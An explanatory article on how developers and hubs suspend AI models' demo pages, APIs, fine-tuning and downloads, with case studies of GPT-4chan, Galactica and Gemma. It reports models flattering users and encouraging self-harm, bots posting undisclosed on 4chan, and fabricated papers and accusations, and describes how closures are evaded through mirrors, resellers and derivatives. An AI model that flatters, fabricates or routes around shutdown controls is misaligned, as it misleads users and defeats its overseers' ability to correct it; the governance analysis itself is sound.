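# Suspending fine-tuning services, API access and hosted model downloads

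## The channels through which a model is used, and who can close them

A trained AI model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training adjusted until the program gave useful answers. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's help. Most people who use AI never handle these files. They type into a web page or an application, which sends their request to a company's machines and returns an answer. Running a trained model is called inference. In hosted inference, a company runs the model for other people, who see only the output.

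Since 2022, developers, governments and the websites that store model files have cut off access to particular models, sometimes for everyone and sometimes for certain customers. They have seldom cut off all access. A model often reaches its users through more than one channel, and a company can close one while the rest stay open. The four most important channels are a demonstration page, a programming interface (API), a fine-tuning service and a file download. A popular model may be available through several of these at once, with a different party controlling each, although *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) places hosted pages, APIs and downloads on a scale from closed to open as if a developer picked only one point.

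| Channel | What the user receives | Who holds the switch | What the user keeps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration page | Answers in a browser | The developer, or a model hub and the companies that run the model for it | Saved answers |
| API | Answers, sent to the customer's own software | The developer, and any cloud company that resells the model | Saved answers, and software that now needs another model |
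| Fine-tuning service | Use of an altered model on the provider's machines | The provider | The training examples |
| File download | The weights | The uploader and the model hub | The weights, and so the model |

### How each channel works

A demonstration page may belong to the developer or to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai where users upload and download models. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, trace the hubs back to older sites for sharing software code. Unlike those sites, a hub can let visitors try a model in the browser without downloading it. Hugging Face does this through a widget. According to the site's documentation page *Widgets*, outside companies known as inference providers run the model, and the widget appears only when at least one of them hosts it. So a demonstration can disappear because of a decision by a company that neither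 made the model nor stores its files. The hub's staff can also turn off the demonstration and leave the files in place, or block all access, as they eventually did with GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from the forum 4chan.

An API lets a customer's software send requests directly to the model. The provider knows which account each request comes from, so it can refuse one customer without affecting the others. Providers also sort customers into access tiers, which are open only to some customers and often carry different safeguards. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and found some form of graded access at all four. Many tiers only limit volume. Anthropic, for example, allows a customer 50 requests a minute in its lowest tier and 4,000 in its fourth. Others restrict who can use a model at all.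 Google requires customers to consent explicitly to extra terms before they can use certain advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

Google can set such terms because it offers Anthropic's models from its own cloud. When a model has resellers, the developer may not be able to shut off every channel itself. In *Deployment Corrections*, a plan for handling AI incidents from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) advise developers to require by contract that any partner with the weights carry out the developer's restrictions. Without such a clause, a customer the developer has cut off might keep using the model through a reseller.

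Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a customer's own examples, which changes how the model behaves. In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads the examples, the provider does the training, and the altered model stays on the provider's machines, where the customer reaches it through the API. O'Brien and colleagues mention two ways of limiting this. A provider can remove the fine-tuning function, which prevents new training but need not affect the models that customers have already tuned. It can also retract particular tuned models, which customers may have built products on.

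Fine-tuning does not have to change every weight. A common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions, called an adapter. For example, a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can add to it the product of two thin tables, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so that the model computes with W + BA. Together, B and A contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as W. An adapter does nothing without its base model, but it is small enough to upload, copy and share in moments.

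A user who downloads a model gets a copy of its weights. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a model open-weight when the public can download its weights. It reserves "open source" for models whose developers also release components such as code and training data, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share them.

An uploader can restrict access to a model's files by gating them. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Gated models*, users must then log in and share their username and email address to get the files, and the uploader may add questions, such as their country or purpose. Approval is automatic unless the uploader chooses to review each request. Access is granted only to individuals, not to whole organisations. If the model's licence forbids distribution in the European Union, the uploader can also block visitors with EU IP addresses.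 Automatic approval is a weak filter because anybody with an email address passes, but it gives the uploader a list of usernames and email addresses.

The uploader can also revoke a person's access at any time and without notice. That person can then no longer download the files, but a copy on their own disk still works. They can post that copy somewhere other than the original page, where it is called a mirror. They can also make a derivative, a new model produced by fine-tuning an existing one, merging it with another or compressing it.

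### Running a model and holding its files

A provider can turn off a model that it runs, but it cannot delete files that others hold. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. The company could do this itself because it controlled the machines the model ran on. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when the paper was written, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can ensure that every existing copy of an open-weight model receives a safety update.

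Closing a channel can still limit who uses a model after its weights are public. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release, meaning that a component is available, from access, meaning that a given person can use it in practice. Large models need expensive machines, so someone who has only a laptop and relied on a hosted version loses the model when the host drops it, even if the files remain on the hub. Casper and colleagues also accept that ending a service can make a model much less accessible, even though existing copies stay usable.

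Cloud companies can also shut down a model that runs on their machines. O'Brien and colleagues argue that most large-scale use of AI takes place on cloud providers' clusters, so a provider could detect a harmful deployment, identify the customer behind it and shut it down, even if the model is open. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) similarly proposes that compute providers suspend the hardware a model needs in an emergency where it spreads by itself. How well this works depends on the size of the model. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats frontier models as small enough that a dangerous one could very likely run on a cluster nobody monitors, and Ansari points out that a model on a consumer's own machine has no network supervisor.

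Sharing weights with a few partners is an intermediate case. According to *The Closing Window*, authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that no one had made another copy. A developer that has shared its weights this way can therefore close the channel without knowing whether copies remain elsewhere.

### Speed, reach, evasion and overreach

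Speed is the time taken to close a channel, measured from either the model's release or an alarm about it. A model may be public for months before anyone complains, so the two measures can differ greatly, and a figure is hard to interpret unless its starting point is given.

The interval has three parts: noticing the problem, deciding what to do and doing it. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency in which all three happen quickly. Between one and two in the morning, a model starts returning answers unrelated to the questions. When customers have marked more than 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule closes the API to all but a short list of essential users. By five o'clock, the security staff have concluded that there has been a hack. The chief executive is asleep, so their team leader orders a full shutdown, relying on a written playbook.

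That timetable depends on the company having settled beforehand who may decide. If it hasn't, it has many reasons to delay, since a shutdown breaks customers' applications and sends some customers to competitors, who may be less careful. O'Brien and colleagues observe that the early shutdowns they cite came within days of launch, when few other products relied on the models, and they worry that companies will hesitate more once many businesses have built a model into their products. The closures from 2022 to 2026 differ most in this middle step, the decision. Carrying it out is usually quick, because revoking a key or hiding a page is a change of settings. Planned retirements are an exception. Ansari records that OpenAI warns customers by email and on a public page, then allows them a transition period.

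The reach of a closure is the share of a model's channels that it stops people from using. If a model has a single API and no resellers, closing the API has full reach. For an open-weight model, nobody can reliably quantify reach because, as Casper and colleagues explain, the use of such models is hard to track. An estimate then has to be based on which channels stayed open and how much money or skill they require.

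Evasion means continuing to use a model through a route that the closure left open, such as a second account, a reseller, a mirror or a derivative. A customer who switches to a competitor's model has not evaded the closure, though the distinction may not matter to someone worried about what that customer was doing.

Overreach is the harmless or lawful use that a closure also stops. It tends to grow with reach when the means of closure is coarse. Banning a single account does not affect other customers, but the offender can easily open a new one. Withdrawing the model prevents this at that provider by cutting off every customer. In June 2026 an order against some users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led to all users losing access. A withdrawal can also hinder research, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) mentions that nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that its provider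 has changed or removed.

### The options in *Deployment Corrections*

O'Brien and colleagues wrote their paper for the situation in which testing before release has missed something. They sort a developer's possible responses into five groups:

1. Restrictions on users: the developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps a list of approved ones and shuts out the rest.
2. Limits on frequency: it caps the number of prompts, of calls the model makes to other software, of end users, or of applications that run on the model.
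3. Limits on capabilities or features: it shortens the text the model can take in, filters what comes out, or withdraws fine-tuning.
4. Limits on uses: it forbids high-stakes applications, offers a narrower version of the model, or cuts the model off from tools such as web browsing.
5. Shutdown: it pulls the model from the market, cuts power to the machines, destroys the model, or bars its return until an independent review has approved it.

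A developer can combine these measures. It might, for example, allow only outside auditors to fine-tune and filter what everyone else receives. The approved list also helps keep a suspension from going too far, since hospitals or power companies could keep a model that the general public has lost. But a list is only as secure as the accounts on it. In another of the paper's invented scenarios, the company abandons its list because attackers could break into approved accounts.

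Bans on customers from a certain region, or on a competitor's staff, are restrictions on users. Ending a fine-tuning service limits a feature. Withdrawing a demonstration page is harder to classify because it looks like a shutdown to a visitor, yet the model remains on the market if its API or its files do. The scheme sorts responses by what the developer restricts and assumes that the developer, or someone else upstream, controls access. It doesn't cover a hub that closes a page against the developer's wishes. It also excludes open models from the outset because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" there. Removing weights from a hub therefore resembles pulling a product from the market, but it doesn't provide the control over copies that the paper requires.

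Later work has kept the five groups and examined what they need to function. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up from the same institute, treats them as points on a spectrum and adds that they depend on thresholds for action and continuous logging. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* criticises the original paper for discussing only company procedure, and calls for technical methods of shutting a model down with less disruption to the services that rely on it. The practical work was still unfinished in 2026, when *AI Security Priorities* listed response playbooks among the things organisations could develop. The steps a provider might have to take include revoking API access and freezing fine-tuning.

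Ansari comes closest to listing what providers can already do. All four vendors document at least part of the sequence from slowing a customer down to suspending access, retiring a model version and closing the platform. Under Anthropic's Usage Policy, for instance, the Safeguards Team can slow, suspend or terminate a customer's access. Ansari rates these measures usable today against ordinary customers if the company running the model cooperates, but inadequate against a highly capable adversary who retrains the model. The second rating assumes that the safeguard is inside the model or works through it. Controls outside the model, such as a gateway that refuses a customer's requests, may be more effective, but only while the model stays behind the gateway.

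## GPT-4chan: a hosting site blocks a model in stages

In the first half of 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, built a language model to write like the users of /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. He fine-tuned GPT-J, whose weights the research group EleutherAI had made public, on a published dataset of more than 134 million posts from the board. The resulting model, GPT-4chan, reproduced the board's style along with its racism, antisemitism and conspiracy theories.

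Kilcher then let bots running the model post on /pol/ without revealing what they were. According to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), nine of them wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, which Kilcher said was more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day. Users eventually realized they were dealing with bots. Vee recounts in *Automated Trolling* (2022) that Kilcher adjusted the bots and sent them back. Within a few days they had written over 30,000 posts.

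On 3 June Kilcher published a video about the experiment and simultaneously made the model available in several ways. The online magazine The Gradient (2022) lists a website where anyone could talk to the model, the code for running it on a server, and a Hugging Face page with the weights and a demonstration. He did not release the code for the bots. No provider could have refused him service. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, told Vice that GPT-3, which OpenAI ran on its own machines, had safeguards against such a project, so Kilcher had to use GPT-J.

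### From the widget to the block

The first complaint came within hours of the video, when Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, wrote to a Hugging Face researcher on Twitter. By 6 June the argument had moved to the model's page. Cramer, posting there as KCramer, asked in *Decision to Post* why Kilcher had thought it a good idea to let the model post unfiltered.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, answered in that thread on 6 June, three days after the upload. He called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but said the company had decided after much internal debate to keep the model, provided that the video and documentation warned about its problems and that the widget was off. Gorwa and Veale describe these as things Kilcher still had to do, but Delangue's wording implies that both were already done, so on 6 June the company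 was willing to let anyone download the files.

Turning off the widget blocked the less dangerous way to use the model. A user called smurtis pointed out in KCramer's thread that the widget gives visitors one message at a time, whereas somebody with the weights can generate and post thousands of messages, as Kilcher had just shown. Turning off the widget also had no effect on Kilcher's own website.

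Delangue had said the company was working on a way to gate models. Several users replied that if Hugging Face intended to gate this one, it should disable downloads until the feature was ready. The company instead rushed out the feature and turned it on for GPT-4chan. Gating on Hugging Face began this way, and for this model it lasted about a day. By the time of Vice's report, which Vee dates to 7 June, Delangue had confirmed that the company was blocking all downloads. Staff first described the block as temporary, then made it indefinite later in June.

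The block therefore came about four days after the release and the first alarm, which both fell on 3 June. Hugging Face had an earlier warning, because Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks before he released the model, when gating was not ready. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, wrote afterwards that the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. A delay would have prevented every download from the site.

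### Why the decision took longer than the act

Hugging Face's terms of service, dated May 2021, already let it remove anything "at our sole discretion" if it had a concern. But as Gorwa and Veale explain, it had no content policy to guide staff on which models should concern them, and none of the trust and safety bureaucracy that social networks have. The company's leaders had to work out a position on the model while its files were available, and they did so partly in public.

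A staff member posting as meg described their reasoning in a second thread on the model's page, *Conditions for availability*. They wanted to support open and reproducible research, to avoid spreading racist, sexist and similar content that hurts people, and to work with the developer and the community. They started with the last of these by asking Kilcher to change what the page said about the model. When time ran out, they had to weigh openness against harm, and they gave priority to avoiding harm.

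Kilcher wrote in the same thread that he would accept any warning, registration or condition, and that the company was free not to host the model. He objected to some of the proposed wording because he did not want to rule out every experiment with human subjects or make the definition of misuse depend on other websites' terms of service. The second objection had some merit. The notice that Hugging Face eventually posted on the page defines misuse as deliberately generating harmful content on websites that prohibit bots, which, read literally, does not cover sites that allow them. Still, the files stayed available while the two sides discussed wording, at first to everybody and then to anyone who passed the gate. Hugging Face could have blocked downloads before negotiating, which would have harmed Kilcher little because the company could have restored access within minutes.

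Hugging Face wrote its rules after the GPT-4chan case. A content policy of August 2022 gave guidelines for comments and discussions but only invited feedback on how to treat models. A revision in June 2023 covered both. *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, also published by the company in 2023, lists the steps staff consider when users flag a model as high risk: making it less visible on the site, asking the owner to gate it, asking the owner to make it private, and disabling access. The last three are close to what the company had improvised for GPT-4chan. Lower visibility would have had little effect on that model's reach because Kilcher's video sent people straight to its page.

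### Downloads before the block, and copies after it

The Gradient reports that people downloaded the model over 1,400 times before Hugging Face removed access. Other accounts say over 1,000. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, attributes the lower figure to a researcher at the AI company Cohere, who was already citing it on 6 June to argue for removing the weights. The two figures may come from the same download counter at different times. If so, hundreds of downloads could have happened while Hugging Face deliberated, although "over 1,000" could mean any number up to the final total.

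Neither figure is a count of people, because one person can download the same files several times. Gorwa and Veale, writing in 2023, could not tell exactly what Hugging Face's download numbers measured. A download count also doesn't record why someone downloaded the model, so it can't support The Gradient's assertion that the downloads were clearly not the work of academics doing research.

Copies appeared elsewhere almost at once. In KCramer's thread, a user who wanted the model for research reported that it would not load even after he clicked through the gate. The next reply directed him to a copy on another site. More copies followed in the second thread, along with checksums, which are short codes that let downloaders confirm that a file is unaltered.

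This left Hugging Face to decide what its page could mention. Someone, evidently Kilcher, asked whether he could link to another source for the model. A staff member thought not, since that would defeat the purpose of the block. The same person then raised harder cases, asking whether the page could link to his project website if the website explained how to get the model, and whether it could keep the checksums, which revealed that copies existed.

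The block also gave some people a reason to make more copies. In the same thread, a poster claiming to represent a Californian company, Cynthia Systems, announced that the company would back up models that platforms might consider inappropriate. The poster said the company was exploring whether it could use GPT-4chan to build a hate speech detector. If that was true, the company was evading the block, but the block was also overreaching by hindering work against hate speech.

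### Did GPT-4chan add any harm to GPT-J?

Few of the leading critics objected to the model's existence. Cramer and Oakden-Rayner both accepted that someone might train a model on 4chan and test how it behaved, but Oakden-Rayner objected that anybody could download it. She wanted a registration system like those medical researchers use, in which applicants describe their project and sign an agreement. One of her examples, the hospital dataset MIMIC, also requires applicants to pass a course in research ethics. Other critics wanted the weights removed altogether.

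Kilcher challenged them to name a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple list of swear words did not. This is a fair test, because closing a model can only prevent harm that people couldn't cause without it. Vee's account partly supports him. GPT-J and the 4chan dataset were both free to download, so a skilled person could still make a similar model after the block.

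Many people who can run a model cannot train one, though, so the finished file mattered to them. According to messages on Kilcher's Discord server, summarised by The Gradient, development took roughly three months. That seems to include more than the training, so the download saved somewhat less time than that. Kilcher conceded that the effect of releasing more information was "never exactly zero" and disputed only its size.

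He had reasonable grounds for thinking it small. Most websites require a login, which makes automatic posting harder than it was on 4chan, and even 4chan had blocked him. He also told Vice that the model was hard to aim at a particular target. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher who wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, was more worried. He told Vice that one person had managed 30,000 posts in a few days and that a coordinated team could do far more. That extrapolation is weaker than it sounds because the 30,000 posts went to a board that doesn't require an account.

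The evidence on the model's output was also limited. Cramer entered four harmless tweets into a demonstration of the model, got offensive or conspiratorial replies to three, and guessed that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' posts were toxic. Three out of four is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19 and 99 per cent. The guess may be too low, since the bots were replying to posts on /pol/ rather than to harmless tweets.

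Kilcher repeatedly said that nobody had shown him a case of harm, and his critics in the threads didn't cite one involving someone who had downloaded the model. The lack of such examples only a few days after release is weak evidence that the model was safe. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was obviously foreseeable and that waiting for the first instance missed the point. I find Keyes more persuasive on whether to restrict the model, though I think Kilcher has the better argument about how much a restriction could achieve.

 

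The case for research use rested largely on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about common misconceptions. GPT-4chan scored slightly higher on it than GPT-J and GPT-3, and Delangue cited the result as a reason to keep the model. The Gradient found that all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. Fine-tuning had probably removed some of GPT-J's misconceptions, which moved its answers closer to chance. On the version with written answers, an irrelevant reply counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so a model can score well without answering the questions.

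The result is therefore better evidence about the test than about the model's honesty. Vee counts that as a real contribution to research. Other researchers needed the model to check the result, but that did not require opening the model to everyone. Kilcher asked researchers to contact him for his bots' conversation logs, and he could have shared the weights the same way.

### Could a gate have kept the model for researchers?

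Hugging Face said it blocked the model indefinitely because it "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" to ensure that people used the model only for research. Hardly any mechanism could meet that standard. Even the medical registration systems that Oakden-Rayner recommended cannot control what an approved applicant does with a file, though they make misuse less likely by screening applicants and holding them to a signed agreement.

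The gate that Hugging Face had just built was much weaker than that, and Gorwa and Veale suggest that a gate with unverified contact details may amount to "friction theatre". It also relied on the uploader's judgement, which the critics disputed. A stricter gate was possible with outside help. In 2023 Hugging Face limited downloads of Meta's Llama 2 to people on an externally supplied list of approved email addresses. For GPT-4chan, somebody would have had to review applications for a model that had only caused the company trouble, and copies were already circulating. The block was defensible on those practical grounds, even though the stated reason held gates to an unreasonably high standard.

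Hugging Face continued to offer gating after the episode. According to its documentation, a common use is to give early access to research models before a wider release. *Unlocking Hugging Face Gated Models in Microsoft Foundry* (vaidyas, January 2026) announced that Microsoft's cloud customers would get access to the site's gated models too.

The GPT-4chan page also stayed online. Staff let Kilcher choose between deleting it and leaving it public without the weights, and said they preferred the second option so that people could still read the discussion. His Hugging Face profile continued to list it, with a last update in August 2023.

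### Why models are harder to moderate than posts

One defender in the second thread wrote that "a model is a tool" and compared it to a knife, which can hurt people or protect them. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge argued that whoever uses a model to do harm is solely responsible for it, and that sharing the model violates nobody's rights. Both arguments are about who is to blame for harm, and neither shows that a private company must host every tool that has a good use. Kilcher accepted that the site could refuse.

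Gorwa and Veale agree that models are tools, and they see this as one of two reasons hosts find them hard to judge. A moderator can read a post and decide whether it breaks a rule, but a model can produce an unlimited number of texts, and its effects depend on what people connect it to. A host could judge a model by the use its developer intended, by misuse that has already happened, or by misuse that seems likely. Gorwa and Veale compare these approaches to legal standards based on intent, knowledge and strict liability. The first is the easiest to apply because the developer usually describes the intended use on the model's page. The other two require staff to follow events outside the site or predict them.

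The three standards led to different conclusions about GPT-4chan. Kilcher denied that he had designed the model to cause harm, and his documentation strongly advised against deploying it without strict limits, but he had already deployed it himself. He argued that his bots were irrelevant to the hosting decision because they had nothing to do with Hugging Face, which only stored the files. That defence would be sound if a host judged only what happens on its own pages, but the host would then be ignoring the best available evidence of what the model could do.

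The second difficulty is that a model can contain content. Researchers found that GPT-J memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data, some of which a user can recover with the right prompt. A model can also combine facts from several sources into a statement that appears in none of them, such as a profile of a private person. The host may discover such content only after people have started using the model.

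Such decisions remained inconsistent even with a written policy. In 2023 Hugging Face removed two models that generated singing in the voice of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Its staff relied on the underlying voice software's licence, which prohibited political activities. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that a co-founder also cited the company's own rule against impersonating people without their consent. The outlet found that the site still hosted models that did essentially the same with the voice of Joe Biden, then the US president.

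The licence might explain the difference if the Biden models used other software, but the rule on impersonation cannot, since it applies equally to Biden and Xi. Hugging Face may have acted only where someone complained, but Gorwa and Veale found a request, partly redacted, for only one of the two Xi models. They could not establish whether it came from a government, a rights holder or an ordinary user. In 2021 a Beijing industry association asked GitHub to remove similar voice models, arguing that they broke Chinese law. GitHub apparently declined to remove them worldwide, and many remained available in Europe. Hugging Face's decision is harder for outsiders to assess because the company deleted the Xi models' discussion pages along with the files.

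## Galactica and Gemma: the demonstration closes and the weights stay available

Five months after Hugging Face turned off GPT-4chan's widget, Meta took down the demonstration page of Galactica, its language model for scientists. In October 2025 Google removed Gemma, its family of small open-weight models, from its AI Studio website. Both developers acted within days of the first complaints and closed only the channel that required no technical skill, so people who could run the models themselves could keep using them.

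### Galactica's two days online

Papers with Code, a project at Meta, built Galactica to organise scientific knowledge automatically. It trained the model on a curated collection that included 48 million scientific papers, while other developers relied mostly on text from the web. The collection also contained molecules and protein sequences written as text, with markers around them so that researchers could ask about them in ordinary language.

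The largest version of Galactica had 120 billion weights. *Galactica* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, reports that this version scored 20.4 per cent on MATH, a standard test of mathematical reasoning, compared with 8.8 per cent for Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion weights. On a test of equations, Galactica scored 68.2 per cent and GPT-3 scored 49.0 per cent. These were strong results for 2022, but Galactica still got about four in five of the maths problems and nearly a third of the equations wrong.

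Meta's publicity was less guarded. When the demonstration opened on 15 November 2022, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that a user could type in some text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". Users soon posted the results. In *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers*, Al-Sibai describes invented papers that sounded roughly right but were nonsense. Silicon Republic reported complaints that the output was biased "pseudo-science" that looked like real research.

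The fault arises because a language model produces likely text, and a reference that combines a real researcher's name, a sensible title and a recent year is likely text whether or not the paper exists. Training on genuine papers can make invented references more convincing without making them true. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, raised this concern. According to *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, he saw the harm in papers that seemed authoritative but were factually absurd.

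Other users complained that the page refused too many queries. Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, found that it returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. The blank results suggest a filter. If the filter was part of the page rather than the model, people who ran the weights themselves were never subject to it, and the page Meta was about to close was more restricted than the weights that stayed available.

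Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November. Most press accounts say that it lasted three days, which is right only if one counts both the first and last days. In its announcement, which *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces in full, Papers with Code thanked people for their feedback and said the team had "paused the demo for now", but gave no reason. A year later, VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model* still said that the model had been public for only those three days.

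### LeCun's reply

LeCun defended the model throughout. After the closure he wrote: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

Casual misuse fairly describes some of what happened, since people were plainly making jokes with the page. But it doesn't answer Black's criticism, because someone who enters a scientific topic and gets back a false paper has used the page exactly as LeCun advertised it two days earlier. The blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022) objected to this combination of promoting a system and dismissing reasoned criticism of it.

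A better defence would have been that every language model made the kind of errors Galactica did, which VentureBeat acknowledges. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later with the same weakness and kept it online. Galactica differed mostly in what Meta promised. A reader who expects a chatbot to make mistakes may still trust a page that offers scientific papers with references. Meta could have dropped that promise and kept the page open, for example by offering Galactica as an experiment for testing and no longer suggesting that it could write papers.

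### Who could still get Galactica

The 17 November announcement said that researchers could still get the models to study them or check the paper's findings. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* took this to mean that researchers had to ask for them. Twelve days after the closure, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) wrote in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that the model's code was still available to anyone.

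The second reading fits better with later use. In September, *SciDFM* (2024) compared a rival scientific model with two versions of Galactica, which had 6.7 billion and 30 billion weights. Researchers normally make such comparisons by running the models, so Galactica's weights were probably still in ordinary research use almost two years after the public demonstration closed.

### Blackburn's complaint about Gemma

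Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024 and Gemma 3 in March 2025, according to its *Gemma releases* list. Developers can download the models and build them into their own products. Until the end of October 2025, they could also try Gemma in AI Studio, where users pick a model and type to it in a browser. Users had to declare that they were developers.

On 29 October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, raised Gemma at a hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee. She said the model had falsely stated that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck had been accused of child rape and that she had publicly defended him. Markham Erickson, a Google vice-president, replied that hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, were a known issue that Google was working hard to reduce. Blackburn answered "Shut it down", according to the exchange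 her office published.

The next day Blackburn (2025) sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a second example. When asked whether Blackburn had ever been accused of rape, Gemma had produced a false account of an accusation during a 1987 state senate campaign and added links to news articles. Blackburn wrote that there had never been such an accusation, that she had run in 1998, and that the links led to error pages or unrelated stories. She gave Google a week to explain the output and say how it would remove the material from the model.

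She also described the output as part of a consistent bias against conservatives, which two examples can't establish. A fair test would ask the same question about many politicians of both parties and compare the answers, but her letter includes no such test. Her complaint about the false accusation does not depend on the claim of bias.

Fox News published the letter's contents on 31 October, in Miller (2025), *Senate Republican demands Google shut down AI model over false rape allegation*. Google announced the removal of Gemma from AI Studio the same day. The removal came two days after the hearing, but nearly eight months after the release of Gemma 3, which VentureBeat's *Developers beware Google's Gemma model controversy exposes model lifecycle* identifies as the version Google pulled.

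### Google's reason, and what it left open

Google said, in a statement that did not mention Blackburn, that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio. "We never intended this to be a consumer tool or model", it added. Google said it was removing Gemma from the site "to prevent this confusion" and that developers could still use it through the API. The downloads also continued.

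The distinction between a developer's model and a public one has some basis. Gemma models are small enough to run on phones and laptops, which limits how many facts they can hold, and Google offered the public its larger Gemini models for ordinary questions. But requiring users to declare that they are developers keeps out hardly anyone. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* argues that, for most people, the distinction disappeared as soon as Gemma started answering questions.

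Google's reason also doesn't explain why it left the API and the weights available. Developers use both to build products, many of them for consumers. If Gemma is unfit to answer a consumer's factual questions in AI Studio, it is equally unfit to answer them in a developer's app, where the user may not know which model is answering.

Senator Marsha Blackburn made this argument in a follow-up letter, which her office quoted in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). By her account, Google had replied that hallucinations were unavoidable and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was a sufficient response. She answered that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, so the model "has not been contained".

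She was right about the closure's limited reach, but her remedy has the same limit. She told Google to shut its models down completely until it could control them, and Google cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. Google also could not simply delete the false story, as her first letter had asked. A model composes such a story from weights that also produce its other answers, rather than storing it as a separate passage, so Google would have to train and publish a corrected version.

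Blackburn also pointed out that Gemini did not fabricate accusations when asked the same question, and argued that this proved Google could have prevented the harm. TechRadar notes that Gemini had search tools and incentives for accuracy that Gemma lacked. Google can add such tools to a model it hosts, but whoever downloads Gemma decides what to add to it, so the comparison is weak evidence of what Google could do about the weights. It is good evidence that Google could have protected AI Studio users without removing their access, for instance with a filter that declined questions about crimes by named people.

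### Gemma's return to AI Studio

The closure lasted about five months. Google's API changelog lists two new Gemma 4 models as available in AI Studio and through the API on 2 April 2026. Google's announcement, *Gemma 4*, encouraged readers to start experimenting there "in seconds". It did not mention the complaint or explain why the risk of confusion had passed.

Gemma 3 then left the API as well, apparently through ordinary retirement. By May 2026, Google's Indonesian-language documentation page *Menjalankan Gemma dengan Gemini API* listed only Gemma 4 models as supported. On Google's developer forum, a user in *Gemma 3 discontinued* complained that the email announcing the change gave less than a month's notice. Others reported in *Gemma 3 API not working* that their requests had begun to fail from one day to the next. One of them wanted the old models back because they had often done their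 tasks perfectly. The retirement ended more of Gemma 3's hosted use than the senator's complaint had.

In August 2026, anyone with a Hugging Face account could still download the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 from Google's *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf* page after accepting a licence, and the site processed requests immediately. Gemma 4 was also available, under a licence with fewer restrictions.

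In November 2025, Blackburn wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, although the figure probably counts downloads, not people. In April 2026, Google reported more than 400 million downloads and more than 100,000 variants. Both download figures seem to cover every generation of Gemma, and Blackburn's may already have been out of date, so they don't prove that downloads doubled in five months. Nothing in them suggests that removing Gemma from AI Studio slowed downloads.

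### What closing a demonstration stops

Closing a demonstration stops use by people who would not run the model any other way. The number of people this stops depends partly on the model's size. At two bytes per weight, the largest Galactica takes up 240 gigabytes, so a user needs at least three data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. A chemist who had tried it in a browser was unlikely to have those. The version with 6.7 billion weights needs about 13 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

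Gemma is easier to replace. The compressed 27-billion-weight file on Google's page uses roughly four bits per weight, or about 15 gigabytes, and the smallest Gemma 3 model can run on a phone. Google's documentation points users to programs such as LM Studio, which provide a chat window for a model on the user's own computer. Someone who used Gemma in AI Studio can install one of these programs and get much the same thing without writing code.

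Closing a demonstration also removes an apparent endorsement. Readers may reasonably suppose that Meta or Google stands behind an answer on a page it runs, and they are less likely to think so when the same answer comes from a stranger's laptop. Meta's closure separated the company from the model's answers fairly completely. Google still produced Gemma's answers on its own machines for API customers and had only stopped showing them under its own name.

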